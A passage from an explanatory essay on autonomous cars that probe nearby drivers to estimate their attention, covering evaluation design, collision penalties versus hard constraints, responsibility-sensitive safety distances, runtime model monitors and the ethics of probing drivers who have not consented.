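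The predictions are harder to assess. The researchers tested each map on a trial left out of the fitting, and every map had a mean squared error below 1, which they compare with a maximum of 4. But the driver's input ranges from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration, so a model that always predicted 0 would also have an error of at most 1. The paper does not compare the maps with simple models like that one, which would be more useful than comparing them with the maximum error.

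The maps also describe the average driver in each group and do not estimate any individual's type. An automated car could not yet use them to predict an encounter, because it would have to know who would cross first before choosing a map.

In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment on how drivers experience the three cars. In the data from that experiment, familiar, responsive driving was associated with less stress. An automated car that probes may be less predictable to the people around it, so a study of probing should measure their stress as well.

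### What an adequate test would measure

An adequate test would include natural lapses in attention. Participants could drive for an hour while messages arrived at unpredictable times and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The automated car would not receive the gaze data, but the researchers could use them afterwards to check its estimates of the driver's attentiveness. In different encounters, drivers would meet an active car, a passive car or a car that made a fixed nudge, without being told which.

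The researchers should fit the model to some drivers and test it on others, then calculate the statistical uncertainty from the number of drivers rather than the number of time steps. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because if 4.5 per cent of drivers were using a phone, as at the roadside, a car that labelled everybody "attentive" would be right 95.5 per cent of the time. The researchers should report separately how many distracted drivers the car detects and how many attentive drivers it wrongly flags.

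Calibration matters most near the probability at which the car would decide to merge. If the car gives each of 300 drivers a 2 per cent probability of being distracted, about six should be distracted, although anything from two to 11 would be consistent with chance. Eight drivers are far too few to check this.

The test should also record how long the car takes to reach a correct decision, including computing time, because an estimate that becomes accurate only after the gap has closed is no use for merging.

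Crashes are too rare for a small study to compare safety by counting them. In the earlier example of probing twice before merging, the probes were worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 107 failures to brake by distracted drivers led to a crash. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need about 320 such failures without a single crash. They can get information from every encounter by measuring the closest distance between the cars and their relative speed.

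Measuring comfort requires ratings from the people being probed, ideally after each encounter and over repeated meetings. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* collected ratings of perceived safety and anxiety after each trial. It also found that as the share of defensive automated cars increased, aggressive drivers changed their behaviour in both left turns and lane changes, moderate drivers changed it only in lane changes, and defensive drivers showed no significant change. A test with one encounter per person would miss this adaptation, and so would a model that keeps each driver's type fixed.

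To find out whether inattention belongs in the reward, researchers would also need to compare the reward model with a perception-based model on the same data. Schmitt and colleagues' lane-keeping model and Banerjee and colleagues' account of selective attention offer starting points for the perception model. Researchers should fit the reward and perception models to responses to gentle probes, then use them to predict responses to bolder probes and to a horn, where their forecasts differ. In the earlier example, a distracted driver brakes in response to a bolder move with probability 0.73 under the reward model and 0.52 under the perception model. If the real difference is that large, testing about 40 distracted drivers with one bold probe each would usually be enough to tell which forecast is right. For the horn, the probabilities are 0.50 under the reward model and 0.95 under the perception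 model, so about ten drivers would be enough.

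## Staying safe when the estimate is wrong

The planner kept the Berkeley car's ordinary driving reward during probes "as a measure of safety", but its penalty for closeness to other cars was not enough to prevent near misses and collisions. Sadigh reports that with this reward the car also sometimes left the road, or drifted from side to side in its lane because of small asymmetries in its surroundings.

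### Why a penalty is not a limit

A constraint rules out every plan that breaks it, whereas a penalty only lowers the total reward of such plans. The planner will still choose one if it gains enough reward elsewhere. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 units, and merging now instead of waiting adds 2 units of reward but has a predicted collision probability of 0.001. The expected penalty is 1 unit, so the planner merges. If the car is also rewarded for information, weighted by λ, a larger λ lets that reward outweigh the expected penalty of closer approaches.

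A penalty of 10,000 would stop this merge and any other that earned 2 units at a predicted collision risk above 0.0002. But even a large penalty can fail if the belief about the driver is wrong, because the planner multiplies the penalty by the predicted probability of a collision. If the planner wrongly assigns a probability of 1 to the driver braking, it predicts no collision, and the size of the penalty makes no difference.

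Even a limit that researchers describe as strict may be implemented as a large penalty. In Mun and colleagues' planner for repeated merges, the car samples 100 candidate plans at each step and averages them, giving less weight to those with higher costs. If a plan's expected task cost plus one standard deviation exceeds 2.5, the planner adds a penalty of a billion, so that plan gets almost no weight. This works as long as some candidates stay under the limit. If all 100 exceed it, the equal penalties cancel out of the weights and the car follows a blend of unsafe plans. The one-standard-deviation margin is also small. If costs follow a bell curve, a plan right at the limit has about a 16 per cent chance that its actual cost will exceed 2.5.

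### How much room a probe uses up

Suppose the Berkeley car probes the driver behind it by braking at a rate a, and both cars start at the same speed. In the t seconds before the follower responds, the gap shrinks by

½ · a · t²

The table applies this to an automated car braking at 2 metres per second squared from 25 metres per second. The last column includes the room lost afterwards if the follower brakes at 4 metres per second squared while the automated car keeps braking at 2.

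| Follower's reaction time | Gap lost before they respond | Total gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 seconds | 0.56 m | 1.1 m |
| 2.5 seconds | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 6.15 seconds (has just begun a five-second look at a message) | 37.8 m | 75.6 m |

The test for distraction is most dangerous to distracted drivers. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react loses 11 times as much room as one who takes 0.75 seconds. A driver following one second behind has only 25 metres, so one who is reading a message and doesn't look up hits the automated car after five seconds, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second.

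The car can reduce the danger by ending the probe early. If it brakes for 1.2 seconds and then regains its speed at the same rate, the gap shrinks by only 2.9 metres even if the follower never reacts. But a short probe reveals less about the follower. The attentive driver whom Schumann and colleagues simulated at 15 metres per second took 1.4 seconds to brake, so a car that ended its probe after 1.2 seconds would have wrongly classified that driver as distracted.

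A self-driving car can't know a stranger's reaction time in advance. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) treats response delay as a trait of the individual driver, because using the group's average delay did not significantly improve predictions for drivers outside the fitted data. It is therefore safer for the car to assume that every driver reacts slowly.

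### Safe distances that ignore the belief

The best-known rule of this kind is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017). They wanted a rule that engineers could verify mathematically, because road testing can't establish the level of safety they were aiming for. They put the fatal accident rate for human drivers at about one per million hours of driving, and their target was a thousandth of that. Demonstrating such a low rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

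RSS doesn't promise that a car will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on all sides can't stop others from hitting it. It promises that the car will never cause one. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

d_min = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_r) − v_f² / (2 · b_f)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear driver's response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_r is the braking that we can count on from the rear car, and b_f is the hardest braking possible for the front car. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its stopping distance after that, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. The formula has the rear car accelerating during the response time because, as *Responsibility-Sensitive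 Safety* (2022) explains, its behaviour in that period is arbitrary and accelerating is the worst case.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values to discussion with regulators. With both cars at 25 metres per second, a = 2, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8, the required distance is 68 metres for a response time of 0.75 seconds and 142 metres for 2.5 seconds. In the earlier example of dense traffic, each car had 33 metres of open road in front of it. An automated car that required either distance behind it would never merge there, however high its estimated probability that the other driver was watching.

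RSS also doesn't forbid a braking probe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies the rules, notes that the car in front may brake as hard as it can and that the follower must keep a safe distance. If a distracted tailgater ran into a car that was testing them, the tailgater would be at fault. *Vision Zero* (2019) generalises the rules to give the front car a duty too. Once the gap is unsafe, the front car may not slow down faster than an agreed braking profile allows, so a strict enough profile would rule out harsh probes.

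A car could apply the formula to the driver behind it anyway, setting b_f to 2 because it will brake at 2 metres per second squared and not at 8. However, the formula only checks that the rear car stops behind the front car. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that if the rear car brakes harder than the front one, it can hit the front car even when its calculated stopping point is safely behind. The required distance should therefore be calculated at the moment the two speeds are equal, when the gap is smallest. This gives 37.5 metres for a follower who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and 3.4 metres for one who takes 0.75, whereas the formula gives 25 metres and zero. A car that assumed a slow reaction from everyone could therefore carry out this probe only on drivers at least a second and a half behind, which excludes all tailgaters.

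A more general method computes every situation from which a driver who was *trying* to crash could succeed, and overrides the ordinary planner when the cars reach the edge of that set. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) tested this with a human-driven radio-controlled car at one-tenth scale. The calculation was too cautious about the human's car and not cautious enough about the robot's, whose steering responded more slowly than the model assumed. A safety buffer of more than about half a metre might have compensated, but it would have stopped the two cars from swapping lanes even when the human was also trying to avoid a collision. The later version, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020), adds a wall along the edge of the road to the calculation,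 because a car that avoids one collision by swerving out of its lane may cause another.

### Limits on predicted risk

Planning for a driver who wants to crash is extreme, and many planners limit the predicted probability of a collision instead. The robot in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (2021) compares this probability with a threshold when it plans and can also switch on a danger signal. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, uses a threshold of 0.01 for a drone flying near pedestrians. A planner with such a limit rejects any plan that exceeds it, however high the reward. But a threshold of 0.01 is less strict than it sounds, since a car that made ten merges a day, each at that limit, would crash every ten days on average.

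The larger problem is that the predicted collision probability depends on the car's belief about the driver. In the earlier example of a driver who brakes ten times and then picks up a phone, the car still puts the probability of "attentive" at 0.998. If one in 20 merges in front of a distracted driver ends in a crash, the car predicts a collision probability of 0.0001 for its next merge. The true probability is 0.05, which is 500 times the prediction and five times the limit.

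Bajcsy describes a compromise that is less sensitive to such errors. The robot uses its model of the person only to rule out actions with a very low predicted probability, and prepares for all the others regardless of how likely they are. In the running example, even an attentive driver keeps speed with probability 0.05 when the car edges in. With a cut-off of 0.01, the car has to prepare for that, so a wrong belief about attention does no harm. The drawback is that the car can't rely on anybody to make room. The protection also fails when the cars are almost touching, because the predicted probability that an attentive driver keeps speed is then below 0.001.

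### Searching for the driver who causes a crash

Engineers can also look for failures before the car is on the road. In chapter 6 of the thesis, Sadigh takes the plan the car would choose using the learned human reward R_H and searches for the human actions that are worst for the car. An unrestricted search would always find a driver who rams it, so Sadigh considers only drivers whose true reward differs from the learned one by less than δ, whatever the two cars do.

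There are infinitely many such reward functions, but Sadigh proves that the computer doesn't have to go through them. It can search over the driver's actions instead:

minimise R_R(x, u_R, u_H) over u_H, subject to R_H(x, u_R, u_H) > R_H* − 2δ

R_H* is the learned reward for the actions that the model predicts. The learned reward may be up to δ too high for those actions and up to δ too low for a dangerous alternative. The driver could therefore really prefer the alternative if its learned reward is within 2δ of R_H*. In the running example, an attentive driver's reward is 0 for braking and −3 for keeping speed when the car edges in, so δ would have to be above 1.5 for the search to include a driver who keeps speed.

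To estimate δ, Sadigh asked a person 100 times to choose between two trajectories. If the person prefers a trajectory that the learned reward scores 0.3 lower than the other, the errors in the two scores must differ by more than 0.3. An algorithm then finds the distribution of errors that makes all the answers most probable.

In a simulated lane change, the search found a violation of the safety requirement once δ reached 0.11. At an intersection, it found one at 0.025, and the two cars collided at 0.05. Sadigh chose δ = 0.1 based on the person's answers, so the lane change passed narrowly and the intersection failed. Confidence in that value is low. The thesis gives it as 0.74, but defines the symbol as the tolerated error, which would make the confidence only 0.26.

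Finding a crash this way is more informative than not finding one. Sadigh suspects that the intersection search sometimes got stuck in local optima, so it may have missed worse cases. But the search also holds the car's plan fixed, while a real car would replan when the driver did something odd.

The method is also poorly suited to distraction. Someone who compares two trajectories on a screen can see both cars, so their answers can't show what they would miss at the wheel. A driver who has not seen the automated car behaves as if keeping speed were worth 1 instead of −3. That error is so large that setting δ high enough to include such drivers would make nearly every merge fail.

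### Noticing that no type fits

A monitor can check the model while the car is driving. One way is to estimate β, as Fisac and colleagues' robot does. In Bajcsy's drone example, fixing β at 20 led to confident but wrong predictions and a collision. When the drone estimated β during flight, it avoided a pedestrian who turned unexpectedly. Always assuming a low β was also safe, but it led to long detours.

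For driving, Bajcsy uses the monitor to adjust the worst-case calculation. A car entering a roundabout starts by avoiding the full set of situations from which the other driver could force a crash. The car shrinks this set if the driver behaves as if responding to it, and returns to the full set if the driver stops fitting the model. In simulation, a car that always used the full set made an unnecessary evasive manoeuvre and abandoned a merge, while a car that shrank the set without checking for a mismatch collided.

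Falling back on the worst case works better for inattention than lowering β. Even at β = 0, which gives the widest possible prediction, the model predicts braking with probability 0.5. That is too optimistic for the earlier driver who had missed the car and braked with probability 0.27.

Any monitor needs time to collect evidence. In the 0.9 to 2.7 seconds that Bajcsy and colleagues' robot needed, a braking probe at 2 metres per second squared would shrink the gap by 0.8 to 7.3 metres. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, the 2026 successor mentioned earlier, speeds up the calculation, but the robot still has to wait for the driver to act. A monitor also cannot detect the error if the wrong type fits the driver's behaviour, as the distracted type did for the aggressive driver.

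### Drivers who learn about the car

The car can change the driver's type as well as estimate it. Its probes can provoke a defensive driver, and drivers who discover that automated cars always yield may stop yielding to them.

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, measured this for a car that used the same best-response model as the Berkeley planner. The car was programmed to slow the other driver down without a collision. Each participant met it 36 times, on a motorway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. In the online study, 45 people chose whether to yield or pass. More of them passed at the end than at the start, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at the start. Ten people drove in a simulator, and they got further along the road in their last encounters than in their first.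 They had practised until they could reliably reach expert scores, so better driving skill probably doesn't explain the change.

Sagheb and colleagues then built a planner that models how a driver's responses change with experience. Twenty people each had 60 driving encounters, spread across this planner and two simpler ones. Only the new planner was still slowing people down at the end. It also had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection. The published statistics overstate the certainty of these results because they treat the 600 encounters in each setting as independent, even though those encounters came from only 20 people.

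The new planner still influenced drivers, but they found it harder to predict and felt that they had to change their own driving more. In a related experiment, the researchers explicitly rewarded a drone for keeping people uncertain about its objective. The reward uses the same measure of entropy as the Berkeley probes, but applies it to the person's uncertainty about the robot instead of the robot's uncertainty about the person.

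Mun and colleagues tried to find a balance with a car that switched between predictable, accommodating driving and deliberately unpredictable driving, depending on how the recent merges had gone. Thirty people each drove 20 merges against three versions of the car, one that switched, one that was always predictable and one that was always unpredictable. People took advantage of the predictable car, and did so more as the study went on. The switching car limited this about as well as the unpredictable one. Median trust on a seven-point scale was 5 for the predictable car, 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unpredictable one. The comfort ratings, in the same order, were 5, 4 and 2.

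Mun and colleagues simulated a car that was both predictable and assertive, and the simulated drivers exploited it as much as they exploited the accommodating one. This does not show that a car has to be unpredictable to be respected, because the researchers had programmed those drivers to turn aggressive whenever they had been sure of the car's intentions for several steps. Nobody tested this car on real people, who might well give way if they knew it would not yield.

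Learning of this kind could also make a probe uninformative. The Berkeley car backs off when a driver seems distracted, so an attentive driver who wants to stay ahead only has to ignore it. In the running example, distracted drivers brake only half the time when the car edges in. If attentive drivers learned to do the same, the car could not tell the two types apart by edging in.

### Reactions that the car has caused

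Feng raises a related difficulty: when a car prompts its own driver, the prompt changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. The driver near the roadworks, for example, looked up from a film because the car had asked.

The same applies to a driver in the next lane. If they were reading a message, they may look up because the robot car has started to edge over, and then brake. The update rule treats the braking as evidence that they were attentive all along. This mistake is harmless for the next second or so, because the driver is now watching. If they then go back to the message, the car still has the high estimate of their attention that its own probe produced.

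Feng recommends that researchers record how the system decided on each prompt, including when it chose to do nothing. Otherwise a prompt may look effective only because the system used it in easier situations. Data from probing cars would need the same record, because a planner that probes only when there is plenty of room will collect mostly calm reactions. Feng also argues that safety limits must hold during the exchange, not only after the answer arrives. For a braking probe, the gap must therefore be large enough for a follower who never responds, at least until the car can undo the manoeuvre.

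### Probing people who have not agreed to it

The participants in these studies gave informed consent. A stranger on a motorway has not, and can't refuse.

One argument for probing is that human drivers constantly do it to each other. Someone who wants to change lanes indicates, drifts towards the line and watches how the other driver responds, and people don't generally think this requires permission. An automated car that isn't allowed to probe must either wait or merge without knowing whether the other driver is watching. Probing can also benefit the other driver, because a car that discovers they are inattentive can stay out of their way.

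One objection to edging towards drivers to test their attention is that the benefits and the risks fall on different people. The automated car's passengers save time, while the greatest danger is to distracted drivers and their passengers. The tests would also add up across a fleet. If a fleet with half a million rides a week edged towards two drivers per ride, 4.5 per cent of drivers were distracted, and half of those failed to brake, about 22,500 tests a week would involve a distracted driver who didn't brake. Human drivers who edge over also usually want the lane, whereas a car with an explicit reward for information may disturb people even when it has no use for what it learns.

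One response is to penalize the car for inconveniencing the other driver, as *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) does. The paper measures inconvenience against what the driver would have experienced otherwise. Engineers can learn the penalty's weight from how considerate human drivers are, or set it higher, particularly when the car has no passengers. This would discourage needless probing. But the car calculates the inconvenience using its estimate of the driver's θ, and the distracted type has a small weight on avoiding collisions. The car would therefore count a near miss as only a small inconvenience to a distracted driver, and the penalty for probing would be lowest for the people at greatest risk. The car should instead calculate the penalty using an attentive driver's weights for everyone.

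The lack of consent matters least for probes that would be considerate driving anyway, such as indicating early or slowing down to open a gap for someone who may want to merge. Edging over is defensible when the car needs the lane and can move back in time even if the other driver never reacts. Braking in front of a close follower just to see what they do is much harder to justify, because a distracted follower could be hurt by a test they did not know about.
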